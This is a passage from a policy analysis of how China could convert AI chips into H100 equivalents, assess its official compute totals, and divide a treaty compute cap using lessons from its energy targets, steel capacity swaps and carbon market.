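| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Huawei made about half of these chips but supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power. Even its output is uncertain. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and aimed to make a combined 400,000 of the 910B and 910C in 2025. ChinaTalk's figures, which draw on later data from Epoch AI, total 1.25 million chips over roughly the same period.

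Many of these "domestic" chips probably contain Taiwanese parts. A chip does its calculations on one or more pieces of silicon called dies. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so ChinaTalk's totals would have required 1.9 million dies. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for shell companies linked to Huawei after the export controls began. That would be enough for every Ascend in the table, although the Chinese foundry SMIC certainly made some of the dies. A centre that installed Ascends with TSMC dies would presumably still meet a domestic quota.

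When the Taiwanese dies run out, Huawei will depend on SMIC. In 2025 less than half of the dies from SMIC's comparable production process reportedly worked, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Each 910C contains two dies, so to supply 100,000 of them SMIC would have to make at least 400,000 dies, while TSMC would need to make about 222,000.

Memory is another bottleneck. Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the dies and feeds them data. The US restricts sales of this memory to China. Even if SMIC makes more dies, Huawei can't build more accelerators unless it can also get more memory.

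Some designers are trying to work around both limits. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, the chip firm Dongfang Suanxin showed the DF1000, which uses an older 14-nanometre process and stacks memory close to the calculating circuits so data travels less far. HK01's *2026年世界人工智慧大會上海揭幕 國產十萬卡AI集群亮相* (2026) lists it alongside new systems from Huawei, Alibaba and Sugon. A register of Chinese chips would need a conversion rate for each.

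### Converting 10,000 chips

Written as a formula, the usual conversion by peak rate is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100 at the same precision)

Blablová and Rahman give the 910C a peak of 752 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. The ratio is 0.76, so 10,000 910C chips count as 7,600 H100e. Nvidia's H20 has a ratio of about 0.15, so 10,000 of them count as about 1,500 H100e.

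The H20 is much better than that at running finished models. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the calculating circuits. The H20's commonly quoted bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,300 for the H100, so by this measure an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s. The table shows how many H100s each set of 10,000 chips would count as under four measures.

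| Measure | 10,000 H20s | 10,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate | 1,500 | 7,600 |
| Memory bandwidth | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| Memory capacity | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Rated power | 5,700 | 10,000 |

The last two rows use 96 gigabytes and 400 watts for the H20, 128 gigabytes and 700 watts for the 910C, and 80 gigabytes and 700 watts for the H100. The H20 figures are also commonly quoted ones.

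A domestic-chip quota raises the same problem. A centre with 10,000 H20s and 10,000 910Cs is half domestic if inspectors count chips. By peak rate it is 84 per cent domestic and passes a 50 per cent rule, but by memory bandwidth it is 44 per cent domestic and fails.

The choice also affects which clusters inspectors would visit under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Its threshold is the computing power of 16 H100s, measured at the 16-bit rate, so an owner could connect 106 H20s and stay just below it. Those chips would have about 10,200 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold three copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter. The cluster would be poor at training a large model, but it could run a very capable one for users without inspection.

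A 16-bit standard will also suit new Chinese chips less and less. DeepSeek has announced an 8-bit format designed for the next generation of domestic chips, according to the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). Huawei's Atlas 950, a system of 1,024 Ascend chips, does 1 EFLOPS at 8 bits or 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so the Atlas 950 equals about 505 H100s at 8 bits. An official who divided the Atlas 950's 4-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate would count 2,020 H100s, four times as many.

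### How Ascend chips perform in use

The peak rate assumes that a chip never waits for data, but every chip does. The most useful measurement comes from DeepSeek, which found that the 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply that percentage to the H100's theoretical peak and get 593 trillion calculations per second, nearly 80 per cent of the 910C's own peak.

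That calculation probably overstates the 910C's performance. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested H100s on large matrix multiplications, they reached only 700 to 750 trillion calculations per second. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60 per cent of its peak. In that case, 10,000 of them would do the work of 6,000 H100s, compared with about 8,000 on Blablová and Rahman's reading. DeepSeek doesn't sell Huawei's chips, so its test is more credible than a manufacturer's, but one result for a single chip cannot show how thousands of them perform together.

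Huawei has had the most trouble with large clusters. Blablová and Rahman describe its software as crash-prone and poorly documented, and large groups of its chips have historically been idle much of the time. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to adapt their programs. Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand chips by mid-2025.

Chinese developers also favour Western chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent say they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. For these companies, a Huawei 910C is worth more for inference than for training, so a single conversion rate cannot reflect its value in both uses.

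The newest clusters may be better, but the evidence comes from their builders. Liu Zhijun, who manages a China Telecom data-centre project in the Greater Bay Area, says a new domestic cluster can cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. He does not name the older system he is comparing it with, so his claim can't be turned into a conversion rate.

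In the same report, an engineer says that the 100,000-card machine in Zhengzhou, at peak speed, does in one second what all of humanity could calculate in 200 years. If each of 8.2 billion people did one calculation a second, that would be about 52 EFLOPS, or half a PFLOPS per card. Each card would then have roughly half the speed of an H100 if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, or about a quarter if it refers to 8-bit ones.

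### Testing the official total

The NDA's total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 is for 16-bit calculations, according to Xinhua's summary of its annual report. The conversion is then:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.61 million H100e

This assumes "dense" rates, which apply to any calculation. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" rates, which are twice as high but require half of a model's parameters to be zeros in a fixed pattern. If local officials copied sparse rates from data sheets, the total would fall to about 800,000 H100e. The summary doesn't specify which rate the NDA used.

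The official figure of 1.61 million H100e would give China 8 per cent of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of just over 5 per cent. Most of the gap disappears once the two counts cover the same chips. In ChinaTalk's breakdown, the kinds of chip that Epoch AI includes come to about 1.16 million H100e, and the other Chinese makers add 200,000. To reach 1.61 million, officials would need to have counted only a little over half of the smuggled chips as well. The official total for 2025 is therefore plausible without deliberate exaggeration, although errors that offset each other could also produce a close match.

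Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) gives a much higher share, citing Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts China at 21 per cent of global computing capacity. His figure probably includes ordinary servers, because it is too high for AI chips alone if the official figures are right. China reported 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, or 2.2 million H100e. If that were 21 per cent of the world's total, the total would be about 10.5 million H100e, but Epoch AI had already counted nearly twice as many half a year earlier.

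The official total is harder to believe when it is followed over time.

| End of | Intelligent computing power, in EFLOPS | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT |
| September 2025 | About 1,054 | Calculated from later growth |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | NDRC |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | CCID, a research institute under MIIT |

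The table's figures come from Digital China Summit (2025) for March 2025, Huanqiu for June 2025, Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* for March 2026, HK01 for June 2026, and Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* (2026) for September 2026.

The September 2026 figure seems to belong to the same series. CCID reported that it was 146 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, between the official figures for June and December. The June 2026 total is also consistent with the series, since its reported growth of 177 per cent implies a total a year earlier almost identical to MIIT's 788 EFLOPS. If CCID also counts at 16 bits, 2,592 EFLOPS equals 2.6 million H100e.

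A similar figure, 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, comes from a separate series by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Their growth rate implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, well below the NDA's 1,590, so the two series should not be mixed.

The official total grew suspiciously fast in the second half of 2025. It doubled, adding 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers had ever supplied only 904,000 H100e, and that smugglers brought in about 312,000 in all of 2025. Legal imports of H20s had stopped in April. Chinese buyers are very unlikely to have acquired and installed 810,000 H100e in six months.

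A change of agency doesn't explain the jump, because the NDA's August 2025 figure of 780 EFLOPS, reported in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), was very close to MIIT's June figure. More likely, officials began to count centres they had previously missed, or owners switched on chips they had bought earlier. Some local governments may also have exaggerated their capacity or changed the numerical precision at which they reported it. The national platform could not have detected all of this, because nearly half of the national total rested on other records. The platform monitored 857 EFLOPS in December 2025, according to Gao's Xinhua report *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025).

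Older figures also show signs of mixed precisions. The 748 EFLOPS of March 2025 supposedly made up 35 per cent of all Chinese computing power. That implies a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS, eight times the 268 EFLOPS at 32 bits that the NDA had reported six months earlier. The percentage probably came from a 32-bit count and the 748 EFLOPS from a 16-bit one.

The series also gives a rough idea of how much Chinese chipmakers would have had to produce in 2026. The total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS between December and September, equivalent to a million H100e or 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs. The only known H200 deliveries in that period came to 20,000 chips. If the increase is real and smuggling was no higher than in 2025, Chinese companies must have supplied most of it, producing about as much in nine months as in all previous years. New factories and bigger orders may have made this possible, but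 late counting could again account for part of the growth. A million H100e is therefore best read as a generous estimate of their output for those months.

### What each measure would reward

Counting by peak rate would suit the internet companies that bought H20s, because Chinese customers' 1.5 million H20s would count as only 224,000 H100e. By memory bandwidth they would count as 1.8 million, while the official total for the whole country at the end of 2025 equals only about 1.6 million by peak rate. A state-funded centre with Ascends would do worse, because 10,000 of its chips would use up 7,600 H100e of allowance while possibly doing the work of 6,000 H100s. If Beijing had ordered the centre to buy Chinese chips, its managers could fairly complain of being penalised twice, first by the order and then by the counting rule. The NDRC might count Ascends at a discount when dividing the national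 allowance, but foreign governments would be unlikely to accept the same discount when counting the national total.

Counting delivered work, meaning the FLOP that chips complete in a year, would remove the penalty for slow software. Use varies widely among China's AI computing centres, especially those built by local governments or state-owned investment companies, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). If officials based allowances on past work, half-empty centres would receive little, and their managers would have a reason to run pointless jobs before the counting date. Once a limit applied, every holder would have a reason to leave jobs out of the log.

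Counting chips by memory capacity would disadvantage Huawei's customers most, since a 910C has 1.6 times as much memory as a standard H100. It would favour developers with older Nvidia training chips, such as DeepSeek with its H800s. Owners could cheat by reporting a version with less memory, since the H100 comes with either 80 or 96 gigabytes.

Power is the easiest quantity to measure from outside the building, and energy officials already measure it. But a power limit favors companies with more efficient chips. With 10 megawatts for the chips alone, a company could run 10,000 of Nvidia's B200s, equal to about 22,800 H100e by peak rate. The same power would run 14,300 of Huawei's 910Cs, equal to 10,900 H100e. Beijing would in effect be giving more compute to companies that had smuggled in B200s than to those that had followed its request to buy Chinese chips. Companies could also hide consumption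 by generating electricity on site, or by attributing some of the chips' power to cooling.

A centre needs about 13,150 Huawei 910Cs to match the rated performance of 10,000 H100s, and they draw 2.2 megawatts more. At Inner Mongolia's prices, the extra power costs some 6 million yuan a year, which a local government could easily subsidise. Under a power cap, however, the centre would also need a larger allowance, which a subsidy could not provide.

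Under any of these measures, holders would want to report a high figure when officials set their allowances and a low one when inspectors checked compliance. The owner of an Atlas 950 could report 2 EFLOPS when applying for an allowance and 1 EFLOPS at inspection, and Huawei's specifications would support both. Officials could prevent this by asking holders only for the model, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, and having one office do all the conversions.

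## Energy targets and factory closures: how national limits reach provinces and firms

Even with an agreed unit for counting chips, Beijing would have to divide one national limit among thousands of owners. It has done this with energy since 2006, setting a target every five years and passing shares of it down to provinces, cities and large firms. In 2016 it began to close coal mines and steel mills by quota. Both campaigns changed what factories did, though often late, and the reported changes were sometimes larger than the real ones.

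### From energy per yuan to total carbon

The first binding target limited a ratio. For 2006 to 2010 the government wanted to cut energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by 20 per cent. According to the State Council's 2012 plan for saving energy (*节能减排“十二五”规划*), energy use grew by 6.6 per cent a year in that period and the economy by 11.2 per cent. Over five years that gives:

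(1.066 ÷ 1.112)^5 = 0.81

Intensity therefore fell by about 19 per cent, and officials declared the target "basically" met. Total energy use meanwhile rose by 38 per cent.

Beijing then added limits on total energy use. For 2014 and 2015 it capped provinces' yearly growth in energy use at rates ranging from 2.2 per cent in Shandong to 6 per cent in Hainan, according to an official table of results by province. For 2016 to 2020 it set a national cap of 5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent, a unit that measures every fuel by the amount of coal with the same energy content. Officials call the combination of an intensity target and a limit on total energy use "dual control".

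| Period | Cut in energy intensity, target and reported result | Cut in carbon intensity, target and reported result | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20%; 19.1% | – | None |
| 2011–2015 | 16%; 18.4% | 17%; – | Growth ceilings in 2014 and 2015 |
| 2016–2020 | 15%; 13.2% | 18%; 18.8% | 5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent |
| 2021–2025 | 13.5%; – | 18%; 17.7% | Provincial energy totals, with exemptions |
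| 2026–2030 | No longer a binding main goal | 17% | No national carbon cap in the plan |

An energy limit applies equally to a factory that runs on solar power and one that burns coal. *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Guangxi, a southern region that missed its energy-intensity target for 2016 to 2020 even though its carbon emissions from energy fell by 2 per cent.

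The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, therefore sets a binding target for carbon intensity and drops the binding target for energy intensity, as Patel (2026) explains in *Q&A*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief. The International Energy Agency's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026) still lists a 10 per cent cut in energy intensity. This is probably a supporting goal, since Beijing continues to include energy saving among the secondary measures on which it assesses provinces.

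The new target still allows emissions to grow. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, a 17 per cent cut in carbon intensity leaves emissions about 6 per cent higher in 2030 (1.05^5 × 0.83 = 1.06). Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air told Patel that the plan allows a rise of 3 to 6 per cent. Total emissions are to be secondary until 2030, according to Enerdata's *China unveils plan for carbon targets and new emission controls*.

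A treaty would cap China's total compute from the first day. Beijing has more experience enforcing ratio targets, such as energy use per unit of GDP, than caps on totals, and economic growth makes ratio targets easier to meet.

### From the State Council to the factory

The NDRC divides the national goal among the provinces. The State Council's work plan for 2016 to 2020 (*“十三五”节能减排综合工作方案*) put the provinces in five bands, with energy intensity cuts of 17, 16, 15, 14 or 10 per cent. It also limited how much more energy each province could use in 2020 than in 2015.

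| Province or region | Required cut in energy intensity | Energy use in 2015, million tonnes | Permitted increase by 2020, million tonnes | Permitted increase, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 17% | 113.9 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Jiangsu | 17% | 302.4 | 34.8 | 11.5 |
| Sichuan | 16% | 198.9 | 30.2 | 15.2 |
| Liaoning | 15% | 216.7 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| Inner Mongolia | 14% | 189.3 | 35.7 | 18.9 |
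| Ningxia | 14% | 54.1 | 15.0 | 27.8 |
| Xinjiang | 10% | 156.5 | 35.4 | 22.6 |

Rich coastal provinces got the strictest targets, while poorer western provinces got the most room to grow. The NDRC's 2021 scheme for revising dual control (*完善能源消费强度和总量双控制度方案*) lists economic output per unit of energy as the main criterion. Others include a province's level of development, industrial structure, potential for savings, natural resources and record under the previous plan. The scheme doesn't assign weights to these criteria, which leaves a lot of room for bargaining. Jilin, in the north-east, took on a 30 per cent cut for 2006 to 2010 and later got it reduced to 22 per cent.

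Every province could have kept to its energy limit for 2016 to 2020 and the country could still have exceeded its cap. The limits allowed increases totalling 680 million tonnes. Added to national energy use of about 4.3 billion tonnes in 2015, that gives 4.98 billion, just inside the cap. But the provinces' own figures for 2015 add up to 4.47 billion, even without Tibet, so their ceilings totalled 5.15 billion. The computing hubs' reported capacities have the same problem.

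Provinces divide their shares among cities. Jiangsu's permitted increase was 34.8 million tonnes, but the province's table of city targets (*“十三五”江苏省能耗总量和强度“双控”目标*) distributed only 30 million. Suzhou, a manufacturing centre, got 6.3 million and the poorer city of Suqian got 0.5 million. The undistributed 14 per cent gave the provincial government a margin for error, which it needed because it had no confirmed energy totals for its cities. It used the energy consumption of the cities' larger industrial firms as a provisional base and said it would adjust the targets later.

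The last division is among firms. In 2025, 930 organisations in Shanghai each used at least 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, according to a 2026 notice from four city agencies. Five of them each used more than 3 million tonnes. At the standard conversion of 0.1229 kilograms of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing a steady 4.6 megawatts uses 5,000 tonnes a year. That much power could run about 3,000 Nvidia H200s and their surrounding equipment, not counting cooling. Energy officials would therefore already know about most large AI sites, but not about a cluster near the 16-H100 threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

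Shanghai's energy targets can reach firms late in the year they cover. The city's economy and informatization commission issued its list of 2021 limits for individual industrial and telecoms firms on 30 November 2021, according to its notice *上海市经济信息化委关于做好2021年规上工业和通信业重点用能单位能耗总量和强度“双控”目标有关工作的通知*. Districts and company groups already had targets, but a firm that first saw its limit in that list had a month left to meet it.

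Firms report their energy use every year, and the biggest connect their meters to an online monitoring system. Shanghai had two outside organisations visit at least 10 per cent of its large energy users to check their reports for 2020 (*上海市经济信息化委关于印发2020年度工业和通信业重点用能单位能耗总量和强度“双控”目标考核结果的通知*, 2021). A firm that misses its target can lose the chance to build new energy-intensive projects.

Results on the energy targets affect officials' promotion. The 2016 plan made them part of the assessment of provincial leaders, but the penalties depended on which target a province missed. A province that missed its energy intensity target was held formally accountable. One that exceeded its limit on total energy use faced public criticism, a summons to explain itself and slower project approvals.

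The 2026 rules for assessing provinces on carbon (*碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法*) are stricter about totals. The Party's personnel department supervises the assessment, and the NDRC carries it out. The five main indicators are total carbon emissions, carbon intensity, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. A province that misses the target for any one of them fails overall. Its Party committee and government then have 30 working days to send the central leadership a plan to correct the problem. The assessment results also go to the Party's anti-corruption body.

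If Beijing included compute in such an assessment, a governor whose province exceeded its limit could not make up for it with good results in other areas. But the 2026 rules let provinces draft their own targets for approval, and the first full assessment year has not ended, so nobody knows how many provinces Beijing will be willing to fail.

### What happened near the deadlines

In the second half of 2010, with months left to meet the first target, officials in Zhejiang, Jiangsu, Hebei and other provinces cut power to factories. In Anping County, Hebei, they also cut power to homes, and the blackouts affected a hospital and traffic lights. Many factory owners bought diesel generators, which kept production going and contributed to a fuel shortage. In November the State Council ordered local governments to stop cutting off households.

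In 2021 the warnings came earlier. Only 10 of 30 provinces and regions met their goals in the first quarter, and Zhejiang, Guangdong, Yunnan and Guangxi got the worst rating on both measures, according to Reuters' *China warns two thirds of regions for missing energy targets* (2021). The NDRC's mid-year *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021) lists nine provinces where energy intensity had risen instead of falling: Qinghai, Ningxia, Guangxi, Guangdong, Fujian, Xinjiang, Yunnan, Shaanxi and Jiangsu. The NDRC suspended energy reviews of new energy-intensive and polluting projects for the rest of the year in the parts of those provinces where intensity had risen, but exempted major national projects.

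A freeze on new projects does little to reduce energy use in the same year, so provinces had to restrict plants that were already running. Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia that also hosts a national data-centre cluster, was one of the first places to do so. Its government told 22 makers of steel, alloys and carbides to limit output from 3 June to 31 December, according to Argus' *China issues new warnings over provincial energy use* (2021). In September Yunnan ordered producers of yellow phosphorus and industrial silicon to keep output 90 per cent below August's level until the end of the year. Factories in parts of Guangdong and Jiangsu stood idle for days at a time.

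The targets were only one cause of that autumn's blackouts. Coal was short and expensive, and power companies lost money on each unit they sold at regulated prices. In the north-east, power cuts reached homes and traffic lights. Yet the NDRC had put Jilin at the lowest alert level on both measures in its barometer, and Liaoning and Heilongjiang at the lowest for total energy use. The cuts there were probably due much more to coal than to the targets. The targets are a better explanation for the cuts in Yunnan and Jiangsu, which were at the highest level on both measures.

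Beijing responded by raising coal output and letting coal-fired power prices rise by up to 20 per cent. It also loosened dual control. The NDRC's revised scheme, issued in September while the cuts were spreading, exempted certain major national projects from provincial limits on total energy use and kept a national reserve of energy quota for such projects. A province that beat its intensity target by enough no longer had to meet its limit on total use, and one that was on course over five years could still pass in a bad year. Provinces short of quota could also buy it from others. In December the leadership excluded both new renewable energy and fuels used as raw materials from the total.

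Most of these changes relaxed the cap on total energy, while the intensity target stayed binding. Beijing could relax the cap because it had set the cap itself. A treaty partner would be unlikely to accept an exemption from a compute limit for "major national projects", since the operators of the largest training clusters would be the first to claim it.

Energy targets have already closed one kind of computing site, the cryptocurrency mine. Inner Mongolia failed its energy assessment for 2019, and its energy intensity rose by a further 6.89 per cent in 2020, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on Energy Consumption Reduction Rate of Per 10,000 yuan GDP* (2021). In February 2021 its planners proposed to shut every cryptocurrency mine in the region by the end of April. The mines used a lot of power, employed few people and had little political support. AI data centres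 have much stronger political support, so their owners could expect officials to look for savings elsewhere first.

### Closing coal mines and steel mills

In February 2016 the State Council set out to remove 100 to 150 million tonnes of annual steelmaking capacity within five years. It also aimed to close about 500 million tonnes of annual coal-mining capacity in three to five years and to merge roughly the same amount into fewer, better mines. Each province received a closure quota, and the central government set aside 100 billion yuan, mainly to resettle workers.

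Provinces and the state-asset commission also filed lists of their steelmaking equipment with the State Council. A company that wants to replace an old furnace must still normally show that the furnace was on one of those lists or was built legally later. A register of chips under a treaty could serve the same purpose.

The government's 2018 work plan for cutting excess steel capacity, *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点*, set a national target of 30 million tonnes and forbade an equal split of quotas. Officials were to start by closing "zombie" firms, which survive on loans and subsidies. By the end of that year China had removed more than 150 million tonnes of iron and steel capacity, plus 140 million tonnes of capacity at illegal induction furnaces that melted scrap into low-quality steel, according to Mysteel's *China issues revised steel ‘capacity swap’ guidance draft*.

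China's 2016 limit on coal mining was crude and quickly went wrong. The government cut every mine's permitted working days from 330 a year to 276, a 16 per cent reduction, however efficient the mine was. Coal prices roughly doubled within the year, and by autumn the NDRC was letting mines work longer again.

### Trading old furnaces for new ones

Closures alone would have frozen the industry with its remaining equipment. Under the replacement rules, a steelmaker may build a new furnace if it or another firm permanently closes an old one. The ratio is:

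replacement ratio = capacity closed ÷ capacity built

At a ratio of 1.5:1, a company that wants to build 1 million tonnes of annual capacity must close 1.5 million tonnes, so national capacity falls by half a million tonnes.

Swap ratios have tended to rise. The rules in force from 2018 required at least 1.25:1 around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and a smaller reduction elsewhere. A province above its total limit could not take in capacity from other provinces. MIIT suspended the system in January 2020 after finding irregularities, then proposed 1.5:1 for heavily polluted areas, as Fastmarkets' *China plans to tighten steel capacity swap ratio, encourage more mergers* reported. A draft from October 2025 extended 1.5:1 to every province, with 1.25:1 for capacity acquired in mergers, according to Stock News' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology Seeks Public Opinions*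 (2025). MIIT issued the final version on 18 May 2026, according to the metals-information company SMM (2026).

In practice a swap can be much closer to one for one. Juxin, a steelmaker in Guizhou, planned to replace two 35-tonne electric furnaces with one of 70 tonnes. According to the company's replacement plan, the old pair counted as 490,000 tonnes of annual capacity under the official conversion table, and the new furnace as 500,000. Juxin therefore got 15,000 tonnes from another Guizhou firm, which was using the rest of its old capacity for an upgrade. The total closed was 505,000 tonnes, or 1.01 tonnes for each tonne of new capacity.

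Even a high replacement ratio can fail to cut output if the old plant was hardly running. Suppose a firm closes 1.5 million tonnes of capacity that ran at 20 per cent and opens 1 million tonnes that runs at 90 per cent. Capacity falls by a third, but output triples, from 300,000 tonnes to 900,000. The 2026 replacement rules (*钢铁行业产能置换实施办法*) are meant to prevent this. Capacity does not qualify if, for two years in a row, all the seller's furnaces together ran below 25 per cent of capacity or for fewer than 90 days a year. The rules also exclude equipment that never entered production, and equipment whose owner took closure subsidies, since that owner could otherwise be paid to close a furnace and then sell the right to replace it.

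### Reopened plants and flattering figures

The first year of steel closures achieved much less than the official total suggested. The environmental group Greenpeace and the Chinese consultancy Custeel calculated that operating capacity rose by about 36 million tonnes in 2016, because most of the closed plants were already idle and other plants reopened as prices recovered. Under the 2018 work plan, officials still had to guard against closed plants and illegal furnaces starting up again. The campaign removed many bad furnaces but did not limit how much steel China made, and output grew from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than 1 billion in 2020.

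The results for energy are better, though the figures are uncertain. For 2011 to 2015, the NDRC recorded that every province had met its target, although Xinjiang had only "basically" done so. For the next five years, Li and colleagues used independent data and found that 22 of 30 provinces had met theirs. Yet the national cut was only 13.2 per cent against a goal of 15, which is hard to reconcile with so many provinces succeeding. Li and colleagues warn that their data and methods differ from the official ones. Some provincial figures may also be wrong.

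Officials can improve an energy intensity figure without saving energy by under-reporting energy use or overstating economic output. In January 2018 Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40 per cent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Its leaders had several reasons to inflate the output figure, but doing so also made the region's energy intensity look lower.

The central government can change the definition instead. It reported a 17.7 per cent cut in carbon intensity for 2021 to 2025, close to its 18 per cent goal, while Myllyvirta's calculation had suggested 12 per cent. He attributes the difference largely to a new method that also counts industrial process emissions, such as those from making cement, and told Patel the revision was "opportunistic". Including these emissions may be better accounting, but adding them at the end of the period made a missed target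 look almost met. A late switch from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings could have a similar effect on a compute target.

Under the 2026 rules, a province that seriously distorts its results through fraud automatically fails its assessment. Assessors rely mainly on national statistics and can send outside inspectors to check them. These rules should deter crude falsification by a province, but they don't protect against the central government changing its method.

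State and private firms did not share the losses equally. The central fund for steel and coal workers was mainly for state firms, although local governments could extend it to private ones. Private owners had most of the illegal induction furnaces and had to close them without being able to use the capacity in a swap. These differences do not clearly show bias, because the furnaces were illegal whoever owned them, and many of the zombie firms at the top of the closure list were state-owned. But they suggest that private companies would be at greater risk of losing chips without compensation if Beijing based compensation on who owned the chips or how the owner had acquired them. Holders of smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore have a reason not to register them.

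Large firms also found ways around their targets. In *Regulating Conglomerates* (2021), Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and fellow economists studied an energy-saving programme for about a thousand of China's biggest industrial energy users. The regulated firms mostly cut output without becoming more efficient, and their parent companies made up about 40 per cent of the lost output by shifting production to affiliates that the programme did not cover.

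### Furnaces and chips

An internet company could shift computing to an affiliate far more easily than a steel group can shift production. Without moving any equipment, it could send computing work to a subsidiary's data centre in another province within hours, or rent chips in Malaysia. Any limit would therefore have to cover the whole corporate group and, if the treaty counted chips by user, its foreign rentals too. Chips are also harder for inspectors to track than blast furnaces, because a lorry can carry hundreds of them to a building that looks like any other warehouse.

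Chips also improve much faster than furnaces, so the effect of a replacement rule would depend heavily on whether officials measured computing power or counted chips. At a ratio of 1.5:1 in computing power, a company that retired 15,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs would give up about 5,100 H100e and could install 3,400 H100e, or roughly 1,500 of Nvidia's B200s. If officials counted chips instead, the company could install 10,000 B200s, equal to 22,800 H100e. Its compute would more than quadruple even though it had a third fewer chips.

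Chips are easier to limit than factories in one respect, because an operator can save a training run's progress, pause it and resume weeks later, whereas a sudden power cut can ruin an aluminium smelter. The rush before a deadline would therefore do less damage, but it might also happen more often. Suppose a data centre's yearly budget allows it to run at full load all year, but a late accounting change shows that it has used 95 per cent of the budget by the end of October. It would have to run at about 30 per cent of full load for the last two months, and the customers with the weakest contracts would probably lose access first.

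A cap on the stock of chips would leave no time for such a rush. With a register updated every 90 days, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, a province that was over its limit in March could not make up for it in December.

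## Carbon allowances: dividing a limit by firm and by formula

Energy targets reach firms through provinces and cities, with room for bargaining at each stage. In the national carbon market, the environment ministry instead calculates each firm's limit with a published formula. Officials who had to divide compute among Alibaba, DeepSeek and hundreds of smaller holders could copy much of this procedure. But the formula would need a major change, because it lets the national total rise with production.

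### Who issues the allowances

Trading began in July 2021 with power companies. An allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. For each year, a firm must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emitted. It can sell any it has left and must buy any it lacks.

In March 2025 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment added steel, cement and aluminium smelting to the national carbon market. This raised the market's coverage from about 40 per cent of national emissions to more than 60 per cent, according to *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026), a review of the year's trading. The ministry counted over 1,300 new emitters with combined emissions of roughly 3 billion tonnes a year, as Down To Earth's *China expands carbon market to heavy industries, sets global pace* (2025) reported.

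Under the ministry's work plan, the new industries' allowances for 2024 equalled their verified emissions, so no firm ran short. For 2025 and 2026, the ministry tied allowances to output and aimed for each industry's surpluses and shortages to roughly cancel out.

The ministry writes the formula, and provincial environment departments do most of the work of applying it. They list the firms, check their emissions, calculate their allowances and send the results to a national registry, which credits the firms' accounts. In Shanghai, power companies file data within 40 days of the end of each month. They had to report their 2024 emissions by the end of March 2025, and outside verifiers had until the end of June to check the reports.

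Power companies first receive a provisional allocation equal to 70 per cent of their verified emissions from the previous year, and the province settles the difference after verification. If a company missed its last deadline or has frozen bank accounts, the province holds its allowances, has the registry surrender what the company owes and releases the rest.

### One power plant

The ministry's allocation plan for 2023 and 2024, *2023、2024年度全国碳排放权交易发电行业配额总量和分配方案*, gives a coal-fired unit allowances for its electricity as follows:

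allowance = electricity generated × benchmark × load correction

The benchmark is a standard number of tonnes per megawatt-hour. For 2024, the latest year that power companies have had to settle, it was 0.7910 for large conventional coal units, 0.8049 for smaller ones, 0.8244 for units that burn coal waste and similar fuels, and 0.3288 for gas units. Units that also supply heat get further allowances for it.

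The load correction helps conventional coal units that run below capacity when the grid needs less from them, since they then burn more coal per megawatt-hour. If F is the unit's average load as a share of its capacity, then:

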